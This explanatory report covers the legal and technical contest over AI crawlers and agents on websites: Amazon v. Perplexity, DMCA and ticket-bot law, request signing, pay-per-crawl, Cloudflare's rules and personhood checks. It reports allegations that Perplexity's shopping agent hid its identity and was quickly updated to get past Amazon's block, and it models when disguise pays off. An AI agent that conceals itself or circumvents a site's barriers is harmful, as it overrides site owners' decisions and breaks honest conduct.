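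Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects to rivals using it on Claude in breach of its terms. Site owners have made similar complaints about AI companies, and the North Carolina libraries banned Anthropic's ClaudeBot, among other crawlers, in 2024. ClaudeBot crawled under its real name, which is an important difference from opening thousands of false accounts, but that may not reassure a publisher whose text ends up in a model without permission.

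Anthropic's response affects all the terms of the break-even rule. It has built new detectors and shares technical evidence with other AI developers and cloud providers, which should lower the chance of success. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival, which would lower their value. To make false accounts harder to obtain, it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which were the routes fraudsters exploited most. Honest students and small companies now face more checks because of what Anthropic accuses three much larger organisations of doing.

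## What have courts decided about sending an agent to someone else's site?

A site owner whose defences fail can still sue. In the United States, owners have mostly accused unwanted visitors of hacking, breach of contract or trespass. All three claims predate AI agents. In August 2026, a federal appeals court had to apply hacking law to an AI assistant that shops inside its user's Amazon account.

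### Hacking, contract and trespass

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Congress had passed its forerunner two years earlier, after a series of break-ins and the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager gets into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Prosecutors can use the Act, and so can private companies. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, an alert from a law firm, lists what a company must prove. The defendant must have:

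- intentionally accessed a protected computer, which in practice means almost any computer on the internet;
- lacked authorisation, or gone beyond it;
- obtained information as a result;
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Arguments about scraping used to centre on whether access was authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database and his motive was irrelevant. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that copying profiles anyone can view without a password was probably not access "without authorization".

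But hiQ eventually lost. According to Ropes & Gray, another law firm, a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

A contract binds only those who have accepted it. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms applied to people using Facebook and Instagram through an account and did not prohibit a data seller from collecting public pages while logged out. Meta dropped the case soon afterwards.

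The trespass claim goes back to *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). Bidder's Edge, which let people compare auctions, queried eBay about 100,000 times a day, at most about 1.5% of eBay's requests. A judge ordered it to stop, partly because similar querying by others might harm eBay's systems. In 2003, California's Supreme Court made such claims harder to win by requiring actual or threatened harm to the computer's operation. The University of North Carolina's libraries could probably have met that standard when bots took down their catalogue, but a shop could hardly meet it over an agent that opens a dozen pages and buys one item.

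After these rulings, a scraper of public pages was safest if it never logged in, but a shopping agent has to log in to be of much use.

### How Amazon and Perplexity came to court

Perplexity released its Comet browser in July 2025. The browser's optional Assistant carries out tasks for the user, including shopping on Amazon. Amazon had already told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not operate in the store, and Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent name that would let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray.

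PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes Amazon's version of the months before the suit. Amazon said that it required all agents to be open about what they were. A Perplexity executive answered that Comet was not "agentic", which Amazon calls false and contrary to Perplexity's own marketing. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Amazon alleges, Perplexity released an update that got past it. (Cloudflare had accused Perplexity of undeclared crawling earlier that month.)

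Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 12 and 29 September. Its lawyers followed on 31 October with a formal letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, in which Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently and of covertly intruding into Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a court decides the case. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon was likely to win, since customers who let the Assistant into their accounts could not give permission on Amazon's behalf. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity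 Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit then paused it just before it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so the ban never took effect.

### Who is shopping?

Suppose a user asks the Assistant for the cheapest batteries that will arrive by Friday. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where an AI model chooses the next step. The servers send back an instruction, such as "open the second search result." The browser on the user's computer then requests that page from Amazon, and the process repeats.

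Perplexity argued that only the user had accessed Amazon. Several organisations supported it, and McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) set out their case in detail in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection*. According to the brief, only the browser communicates with Amazon. It stores the password on the user's device and keeps the user logged in with a cookie, as Chrome and Firefox do. Most Amazon pages are also open to anyone. They argued that if a shop could use hacking law against tools it disliked, it would have a veto over how people use the web and could use it against competitors. The signatories include Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and an association representing data collectors, so some have an interest in the outcome. Their description of the technology is still good evidence, because the court found it consistent with both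 companies' accounts.

Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers actively steered the Assistant through password-protected pages. In the battery example, the user sets the goal, and Perplexity's model determines nearly every click. Amazon also had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA for using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. Perplexity also had its users' consent and had received a letter telling it to stop.

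The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision rested on whether Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers, not on whether it was authorised to. The three judges took accessing a computer to mean entering it, and they read the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" does so, as referring to a person. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one that enters. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and the judges held that receiving screenshots and returning instructions does not amount to entry, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

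The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the company in that case had caused messages to go out on Facebook directly. Ropes & Gray notes that the earlier court had focused on authorisation and assumed access without much analysis. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. A ruling for Amazon might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping an agent gain access. This is probably the best argument for the result, because the same words define both the crime and the civil claim.

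Their account of access is easier to question. Amazon receives the same clicks whether a model's instructions pass through the user's laptop or come straight from a data centre, and in both cases a customer has asked for the purchase. Distinguishing between the two routes fits the ordinary meaning of entering a computer but has little to do with the harm a shop might complain about.

### What the ruling leaves open

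The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They decided only what access means under the two hacking laws, for this product and on the evidence so far. Cooley points out that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the site directly, could still lead to liability. The decision concerned a temporary order, so the district court may decide differently once it has all the evidence.

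Other legal claims remain, and Wilson Sonsini, also a law firm, mentions trespass, interference with contracts and the law against circumventing copy protection. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The decision does not require Amazon to let agents in, and Amazon may still block them by technical means.

Amazon may struggle to show how the Assistant has harmed it. As part of its evidence of lasting harm, Amazon said the Assistant might not pick the best price or product. The judges found this weak, and Amazon's security concerns did not persuade them either. An agent's purchase is still a sale, so Amazon's losses may come mainly from ads that nobody sees and from having less influence over customers. Those losses could be large, but they are hard to describe as damage to a computer.

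### Amazon since August

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling had weakened site owners' power to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, but Meta had declined. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had accepted.

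*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of the store. Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. That addresses one security concern, but not Amazon's objection that it never agreed to let Muse use its store.

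On 21 September, Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that, according to Constantin, relies on contract law. It accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. This is only an allegation, but it matters because the August ruling depends on what those servers do. If Amazon could prove that they had contacted Amazon's servers, it could try to revive the hacking claim. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

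### Suing over a broken barrier

Other companies have turned to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress wrote mainly to stop people from breaking the copy protection on films and music. Section 1201 bans circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work and selling tools made for that purpose. A plaintiff does not have to prove that the copying infringed copyright.

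Reddit sued Perplexity and three data collectors under this law in October 2025, alleging that they got around Google's defences to take Reddit posts from search results. Reddit says it published a test post that only Google's search crawler could read, and that the content appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. The test resembles the planted details that Seiden and colleagues used. It is fairly good evidence that the text passed through Google, but it doesn't show how anyone obtained it from there.

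Google's suit over its search results is based on the same law. The defendant, a scraping company, asked the court to dismiss the case in early 2026.

Both suits face similar objections. Google's results are public, so a judge might decide that the barrier controls automated traffic and not access to a work. Much of the material also belongs to someone else, since Reddit's users wrote the posts and other publishers own most of the text and pictures in Google's results.

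A win would be worth a lot, because courts can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. By the rule from the robots.txt example, if a page is worth 3 cents and the penalty is $200, a 1 in 6,000 chance of having to pay is enough to make complying the better choice. The threat deters small companies less, because they cannot lose more than they own.

A request in robots.txt probably does not count as a barrier under section 1201. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a federal judge in New York held in December 2025 that the file does not control access to a page, comparing it to a "keep off the grass" sign on a lawn. Publishers who want the protection of section 1201 therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to replace requests with barriers.

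### Ticket bots

Congress wrote one law specifically for acquisitive agents, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. It bans people from getting around the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or keep the queue fair. It also bans reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the evasion or should have known about it. Using software to buy tickets within the rules does not by itself break this law.

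The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought its first enforcement cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed. Three New York brokers accepted penalties of over $31 million but had to pay only about $3.7 million, because they could not afford the rest.

President Trump ordered stricter enforcement in March 2025, and that August the FTC sued a broker in Maryland. The FTC alleged that the broker bought nearly 380,000 tickets in just over a year for about $57 million and resold a large share of them for about $64 million. In September, the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, accusing them of knowingly letting brokers exceed ticket limits because they earned fees again on each resale. The claim is unusual because the FTC is accusing the owner of the defences of helping brokers get past them. The companies deny wrongdoing.

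### The European opt-out

European Union law gives a site's request more weight. A 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners of online material should reserve it in a machine-readable form. Research organisations and cultural institutions may mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects.

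Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The accompanying code of practice commits signatories to follow robots.txt, the file that a New York judge compared to a sign on a lawn. In Europe, the file can thus make copying unlawful.

The reservation has to take the right form, however. A German photographer sued LAION, a non-profit organisation, for using one of his pictures to build an AI training dataset. The terms of the agency that displayed the picture prohibited automated collection. In December 2025, Hamburg's higher regional court ruled for LAION, partly because those terms were in ordinary prose that software could not be expected to interpret in 2021. The same wording might be sufficient today, since a language model can interpret it.

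The opt-out covers only copying, so it does little about an agent that opens a page to buy something. An owner who wants to enforce it must still find out who copied the work, which is as difficult in Europe as anywhere else when the scraper is disguised.

### Do the rulings reward disguise?

Concealing its agent made no difference to Perplexity's position under American hacking law. The judges asked who entered Amazon's computers, and the answer would have been the same if the Assistant had announced itself. In practice, however, Amazon could have blocked a declared Assistant at once, and no court has given agents a right to enter. As the law stands, a developer whose agent is built like Comet can therefore gain access by not identifying the agent, and faces no hacking claim for doing so.

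An agent's design matters too. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents visit. Agents built this way run on the user's computer, and Fayolle and colleagues found such agents harder to recognise. The design also keeps passwords on the user's device, so developers have good reasons to choose it that are unrelated to evasion.

Other laws penalise concealment. hiQ lost partly because of fake profiles, and both section 1201 and the BOTS Act apply to people who get around a control. But these laws take effect only once an owner has set terms or built a barrier, and then traced whoever ignored them. They give a collector a reason not to get caught, which is weaker than a reason to identify itself. Some proposals would encourage agents to identify themselves by giving those that do some right of access.

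### Can the law reach whoever controls the agent?

A Comet user can switch the Assistant off or give it a different task, but only Perplexity can make it identify itself, stay out of a particular shop or stop when it meets a barrier. If Amazon's account is right, Perplexity changed the behaviour of every copy within a day in August 2025. The Ninth Circuit still treated the user as the one who accesses the site, and the terms of service it preserved in a footnote are for users.

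Eric Goldman, a law professor, says in comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, that Amazon might pursue its own customers if Perplexity is not responsible. People could then face legal risk if they don't check whether each site they visit permits their software. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy tickets, although the brokers apparently operated it. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster might have had a complaint only against the brokers. Goldman suggests that the two cases may be compatible if a developer becomes responsible once it helps its users enough, but nobody yet knows how much is enough.

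Amazon is unlikely to sue many shoppers, because they are worth more to it as customers. It could close their accounts, but that would punish people for a design choice they did not make and may not know about. A claim that Perplexity induced customers to break their agreements with Amazon would instead target the company that writes the software. Amazon would have to prove that Perplexity knew of the terms and that the breaches caused a loss. Knowledge should be easy to prove from Amazon's letters to Perplexity, but loss may be much harder.

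## Can identification, payment and shared rules replace the contest?

A site can't treat honest agents better than dishonest ones unless it can tell who runs them. The user-agent line doesn't prove this, because any program can send the one Google's crawler uses. Several companies therefore want agents to sign their requests cryptographically, so that sites can admit, refuse or charge each operator.

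### How an agent signs its requests

The best-known scheme is Web Bot Auth, which builds on an existing internet standard for signing web requests. It works in four steps:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers details such as the site's name and an expiry time, and travels with the request.
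3. The site, or the delivery network in front of it, fetches the public key and checks that the signature fits the request and is still valid.
4. If the signature passes, the site applies whatever rule its owner has chosen for that company.

Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes verification. An impostor who copies a signature cannot use it on a different site or after it expires.

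However, a signature proves only that the key's holder made the request. A scraper's operator can publish a key too, just as spammers authenticate their own email domains. The signature also doesn't show whose instructions the agent is following or what will happen to the page afterwards. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) acknowledges that identity doesn't guarantee responsible behaviour.

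Akamai gives the example of a reseller who tricks a well-known shopping agent into buying up sale items through several accounts. Every request carries a genuine signature. If the shop cannot tell the agent's users apart, it must either tolerate the reseller or block everyone who uses the agent.

Akamai's answer is a further layer called Know Your Agent. An agent registers with an identity service and receives an encrypted token, which it sends with every request. The token can include the user's identity and what the agent intends to do. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol works similarly for shops and adds payment details.

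These tokens would help a shop stop one bad customer, but they would also reduce privacy. Akamai hopes they will let site owners contact the people behind agents and win them back as visitors. Someone who can now read a page anonymously might have to give a name if they sent an agent instead. Lee and Becker propose a lighter version, in which a request names the company the agent works for. They admit that this kind of trust may not extend to users who cannot risk being identifiable.

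Signing requests is also harder in practice for agents that run in the user's own browser. A single private key stored on millions of laptops would not stay secret for long, so the developer would have to sign each request on its own servers or give each copy of the agent its own key.

### Charging for pages

Once a site can identify a crawler, it can charge the crawler's operator for access. In a pay-per-crawl system, the server answers a crawler's request with a price instead of the page. If the crawler accepts the price, it repeats the request with a promise to pay, and an intermediary collects the money and passes it on to the site. Requests must be signed, since otherwise one company could charge its crawling to another.

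Cloudflare opened a pay-per-crawl marketplace in July 2025. A year later, it announced a different plan, to pay publishers when their work shapes an AI answer (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). At that point, customers could only join a waiting list for the tool, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*.

Paying per answer makes sense because AI companies reuse the pages they fetch. Akamai writes that publishers usually base the price of a page on their advertising revenue. Suppose a publisher earns 1 cent in advertising per human visit, and an AI company pays 1 cent to fetch an article. If the company then answers 50 people's questions from the stored copy, and 10 of them would otherwise have visited the site, the publisher has lost 10 cents and earned 1. But under payment per answer, the publisher would have to rely on the AI company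 to report how often it used the copy, because a site can only count how often a crawler fetches the page.

Licences in robots.txt let a site state its terms without negotiating. Allen's *Giving users choice with Cloudflare's new Content Signals Policy* introduced Content Signals, which let a site owner allow or refuse three uses: search, input for AI answers, and AI training. Omitting a signal expresses no preference. In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing a fourth signal, which lets the owner specify whether a visitor must store nothing, may quote and link, or may reproduce the whole text. Another standard, Really Simple Licensing, also lets a site state a price.

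By September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains were using Cloudflare's service to refuse AI training (Cloudflare, 2025). Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that a year later, 17% of Cloudflare's sites blocked training and under 1% blocked search. These figures count refusals, which do not earn the sites any money.

Most public revenue figures are for large private deals. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, cite press reports that put News Corp's agreement with OpenAI at over $250 million and its agreement with Meta at up to $50 million a year. A small site lacks that bargaining power, and at 1 cent a page, 10,000 paid requests a month would bring it $100.

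Akamai warns that AI companies may also lose interest in licensing if every site sets its own price. Pattison and colleagues are more hopeful, because an agent could decide for its user whether an article is worth a few cents. Bandara and colleagues reject charging for every query. In their scheme, a page that is free for a person stays free for that person's agent, within a rate limit, and subscriptions are measured by the amount of text the agent reads.

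### Cloudflare's new rules

Cloudflare's plan of July 2026 gave site owners separate controls for search, agent and training crawlers. The most contentious part was a proposal to apply the strictest relevant rule to crawlers with more than one purpose. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, so a site that blocked training would also have blocked Google's search crawler.

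Cloudflare retreated before the plan took effect. On 21 August, Lee, in *Say it once*, announced milder defaults. New customers who say that they earn money from advertising start with a setting that disallows training, and all others start with no restrictions. Then, on 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" label for the combined crawlers of Apple, Google and Microsoft. Rijo describes the four settings that site owners can now choose for training:

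| Setting | Training-only crawlers (Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI) | Combined crawlers (Apple, Google, Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admit | Admit |
| Disallow AI training | Block | Admit for search, with a request not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Block on those pages | Block on those pages |
| Block | Block everywhere | Block everywhere, including for search |

Lee lists four conditions that the operator of a combined crawler must meet to keep its access to sites that disallow training:

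- It respects a "no training" preference in robots.txt.
- It lets sites opt out of AI summaries.
- It shows site owners which of their pages were available for training, along with figures on their search results.
- It can show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search ranking.

Microsoft received the label before it fully supported training opt-outs. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple already honour these opt-outs, but Bing does not yet support the robots.txt rule. Microsoft aims to add support in early 2027.

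A wider promise followed at the end of October, when Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft pledged to support a common robots.txt signal for opting out of AI training, according to *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026). CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) explains that one instruction would replace the separate commands publishers now write for every bot. It would also cover any new crawler from the four companies, even if the publisher didn't know its name. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out that the signal governs how a company uses content but does not keep its bots out. Meta, which also runs a large training crawler, is not among the companies named.

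### How would anyone notice a broken promise?

A site can tell from its logs whether a crawler obeys access rules, for example whether it opens forbidden pages or keeps sending requests after the server has signaled it to slow down. In October 2026, Cloudflare announced continuous checks for these two behaviors in the bots it has verified. It also publishes on its Radar site which AI companies follow good practice and which do not.

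A promise about how content will be used is much harder to check. Google's crawler, for example, fetches a page the same way whether or not Google will train on it. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) describes disclosure as a condition of verification, but the companies make these disclosures themselves, so a list of pages marked as unavailable for training is only a company's own account of what it did.

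Planted details, like those Seiden and colleagues used, could provide some independent evidence. A site could serve an invented fact only to Google's crawler and disallow training. If a later Google model repeated the fact with search switched off, that would suggest Google had trained on the page anyway. A model's failure to repeat it would prove little, since models don't retain most details that appear only once in their training data. The test would also take months, because the site would have to wait for a new model.

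Punishing a breach may be even harder. Cloudflare could withdraw the label, but a site that then blocked Google's crawler would lose its search traffic. The threat of blocking works better against a training-only crawler, because a site can block it without losing that traffic.

### Proving that the visitor is a person

The opposite approach is to ask people for proof and treat everyone without it as software. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described a version of this in 2024, called **personhood credentials**. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not yet have its credential, then puts one on their phone. When a website requests proof, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The site receives a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit but differs from the person's pseudonyms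 elsewhere. It can therefore limit or ban a visitor without learning their name, and neither the issuer nor other sites can track the person across the web.

These credentials don't show that a person is at the keyboard. The holder can let an agent use one, or rent it out. What they do is limit how many visitors one collector can pretend to be. If *r* is the daily rent for a credential and *L* is the number of pages it can open in a day, renting adds this much to the cost of each page:

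added cost per page = *r* ÷ *L*

If renting a person's credential cost $1 a day, an invented figure, and each credential allowed 200 pages a day, the rent would add half a cent per page. That is well below the 2.25 cents that the most expensive scraping services charge. But a collector that wanted a million pages in a day would need 5,000 people willing to rent out their credentials. Credentials would therefore hinder bulk collection mainly by making it hard to organise. They suit ticket sales better, because a shop can limit each person to four tickets without bothering ordinary customers.

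**Device attestation** requires less information. The maker of a phone or its operating system vouches that the device is genuine and its software unaltered. A well-designed system passes this on as an anonymous token, so the site receives no other information about the device. Attestation doesn't show who is using the phone, and a genuine phone can run an agent. But it would make it harder to copy signs of trust from one machine to another, as Ousat and colleagues did.

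### Google's device and hand checks

In spring 2026, Google began requiring Android phones to have a recent version of Google Play Services, a package of its own software, to pass reCAPTCHA. Most owners already have it, but McNeal (2026) writes in *Google wants you to prove you're human* that the rule is a serious problem for people who use GrapheneOS or another version of Android without Google's software. Some of them chose such a system for privacy, and reCAPTCHA now treats them as suspicious because of it.

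By July Google was also testing a check that uses the visitor's camera. The visitor waves or makes another gesture, and a model locates 21 points on the hand to decide whether the hand is real. Google says it records no sound, never links the videos to a person's identity and deletes them after the check. But it also says it uses and stores the information it collects under its general privacy policy, so McNeal is unsure whether Google keeps any data. Visitors cannot confirm the deletion themselves.

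The gesture test would shut out people who have no camera, cannot make the required hand movements or do not want to film themselves. Google replies that anyone who fails the test or cannot do it gets the older visual and audio puzzles. This fallback makes the test fairer but no more secure than those puzzles, which software can solve. According to McNeal, testers had already found ways to fool the gesture check itself.

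Under any scheme of this kind, a site must either exclude people who lack the right phone, document or body, or offer an easier alternative that scrapers will also use. Supporters of personhood credentials answer that several issuers could offer different ways to qualify, so that nobody depends on a single company or document. This would help people who distrust one issuer, but each extra issuer would let the same person hold one more credential, and the scheme would be only as strict as its least careful issuer. For reading pages, the most reasonable compromise seems to be to accept weaker proof but set a lower limit on what the visitor can do, so that a wrongly suspected person could still open a few dozen pages.

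### Should a site be free to refuse an agent?

Pattison and colleagues want sites to lose some of their freedom to turn agents away. They propose three principles:

- **Delegation:** people who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent they have authorised.
- **Transparency:** agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them, and platforms should disclose which agents they block and why.
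- **Proportional restriction:** a platform should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, and by the least restrictive means that works.

Pattison and colleagues argue that an agent needs no permission of its own, because it exercises a right its user already has. In the same way, a relative may decide for a patient who can't speak for themselves, and a hospital that ignored the relative would be ignoring the patient. They also hold that a site shouldn't dictate which agent a visitor uses, just as it shouldn't dictate which browser. If a page allows anonymous visits, the agent could show that somebody has authorised it without revealing who.

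Their list of legitimate reasons for blocking includes server load, fraud, safety, other people's privacy and protecting spaces meant for people, such as support groups. Under it, Wikipedia could still have banned the AI agent that began writing articles there in March 2026, but Amazon could not block a rival's shopping assistant to protect its own.

Site owners, by contrast, pay for the servers and the content, and believe this entitles them to choose whom they serve and on what terms. In Cloudflare's July 2025 announcement, Roger Lynch, chief executive of the publisher Condé Nast, calls for innovation "built on permission and partnership". Sharon Moshavi, who leads the International Center for Journalists, says in Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare to let customers block AI web crawlers* that bots take journalists' work for free while newsrooms struggle to stay open.

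Pattison and colleagues reply that the law already lets people use screen readers and ad blockers even if a site's owner objects. They distinguish agents from training crawlers. An agent that also collected training data would exceed its user's instructions, and sites could block it.

The two sides disagree most about advertising. Pattison and colleagues suggest that protecting advertising income may not be a legitimate reason to block agents, since an agent that skips adverts does what an ad blocker does. The comparison is fair for one reader, but a newspaper that can survive a minority of readers using ad blockers might close if most of its readers sent agents. Pattison and colleagues accept that advertising income could vanish before anything replaces it, and say that sites could then impose restrictions based on cost. It is unclear how this is consistent with their view of advertising,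 or how much income a publisher would have to lose first.

They also claim that an AI agent gains no private benefit from the access it borrows, unlike a friend who uses your subscription. But the agent's developer does benefit if it reuses the page to answer other people, as Chen and colleagues saw three companies do. This reuse is closer to sharing a subscription than to using a browser.

The proposal is strongest against large platforms that block rivals and weakest for small sites. A volunteer project would struggle to gather evidence about each kind of agent and would probably have to prove its case against a company with lawyers. Exempting small sites would remove much of this difficulty. One of the paper's authors works for Imbue, a company that develops AI agents, so the proposal would also serve a commercial interest.

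None of these principles is law. Pattison and colleagues note that US competition law generally doesn't require a company to help its competitors, and they expect disclosure rules to be the easiest to pass. Those rules would be useful even on their own, because a user whose agent fails on a site often can't tell whether the site blocked it or the agent was bad at the task.

### Who would run the gates?

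In principle, signed identity needs no central authority, since any site can fetch a public key and check a signature. But the owner of a small site who sees a valid signature from an unknown company still has to decide whether to trust that company. Most will leave that decision to Cloudflare or a similar firm.

Cloudflare would then hold a great deal of power. It defines the categories, decides which bots count as verified and blocks unverified bots by default on the sites that use its bot protection. A company that loses its trusted status loses it across Cloudflare's whole network. Cloudflare also sells the defences, plans to handle the payments and runs a platform where other people run agents. Archivists, students and start-ups would need Cloudflare's approval to crawl many sites.

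Even so, Cloudflare could not impose its original terms on Google. It had told Britain's competition authority that forcing Google to use separate crawlers was the only technical solution that would give publishers a real choice, and complained in the same submission that the authority's milder proposal "delegates the definition and implementation of those rights back to Google". Cloudflare's September arrangement also relies on Google to carry out its promise. The authority has better means of enforcement. It has designated Google as having special power over search, where Cloudflare puts Google's UK share at 90%, and can therefore impose binding requirements backed by sanctions.

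The September rules may strengthen the largest companies. A site that disallows training blocks the training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic but admits Google's crawler, relying on Google's promise not to train on the page. Lee and Becker had warned in July that combined crawlers give established search companies an unfair advantage and encourage newcomers to be evasive. Google also runs reCAPTCHA and the Android software that reCAPTCHA now checks for, so it helps decide which people and which rivals' agents can enter other companies' sites.

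### When is it cheaper to be honest?

A collector has little reason to sign its requests if a signature only makes it easier to block. Suppose that an agent's developer must choose between declaring the agent everywhere and disguising it everywhere. Let *v* be the value of a page, *s* the share of sites that admit the declared agent and *f* the fee they charge. The disguised agent gets in with probability *q*, at a cost of *c* per attempt and an expected loss of *k* from getting caught. Declaring is better if:

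*s* × (*v* − *f*) > *q* × *v* − *c* − *k*

The table uses invented figures, with a page worth 5 cents and an attempt in disguise costing 1 cent. It shows how many sites would have to admit the declared agent before declaring paid off:

| Conditions for disguised agents | Entry is free | Entry costs 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% get in, with no penalty | 70% | 87.5% |
| 90% get in, with an expected penalty of 1 cent | 50% | 62.5% |
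| 50% get in, with no penalty | 30% | 37.5% |

Defences make collectors more willing to identify themselves by making disguised scraping less reliable. The cost of getting past those defences also limits what a site can charge, because few collectors will pay 1 cent for a page they can scrape for a tenth of a cent. Identification and payment therefore depend on the contest they are supposed to replace, because collectors have little reason to pay for open access unless site owners keep detecting disguised visitors.

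Site owners also influence the result through *s*. If they block every agent that declares itself, *s* is zero, and declaring is worthwhile only if the penalty at least equals the full profit from hiding. Pattison and colleagues' presumption of access would raise *s* by law and require agents to identify themselves in return.

A company can declare its agent on sites that welcome it and disguise it elsewhere, or pay someone else to do the scraping. Among a group of publishers that Akamai examined, detected scraping was eight times the volume of traffic from declared AI bots. Akamai thinks this is partly because strict robots.txt rules keep declared bots away. A company has more reason to declare its agent everywhere if hiding it on one site could damage its reputation with all of them, but the site first has to trace the scraper to the company paying for it.

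Search engines already have good reason to sign their crawlers' requests, since nearly every site owner wants those crawlers to visit. Operators of shopping agents may do the same if shops decide that a verified customer is worth more than the lost advertising. AI developers will probably sign their training crawlers' requests to publishers that sell licences. The operator of a ticket bot that exceeds purchase limits would gain nothing by identifying it, whatever the fee.

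## What goes wrong when people drop out of the loop?

People are out of the loop when they no longer approve an automated system's individual decisions, or can no longer follow them. For single visits to a website, this happened long ago, because a site has to answer within about a second. Until recently, people still wrote the new rules and disguises, but software now does part of that work.

### What people still decide

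Pope, in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, presents a Cloudflare bot detector that retrains continuously on live traffic instead of waiting for a new release. Each new version first scores visits without affecting them, and Cloudflare holds it back if it would treat human visitors worse than the current one. The company also plans "disposable" rules. Software would search recent traffic for signs of a particular attack, write narrow rules against it, and add and withdraw them at random intervals so that attackers could not learn them. At launch, only the retraining was running. Cloudflare's *Building unique, per-customer defenses against advanced bot threats in the AI era* (2025) describes a related system that learns each customer's normal traffic and flags departures from it.

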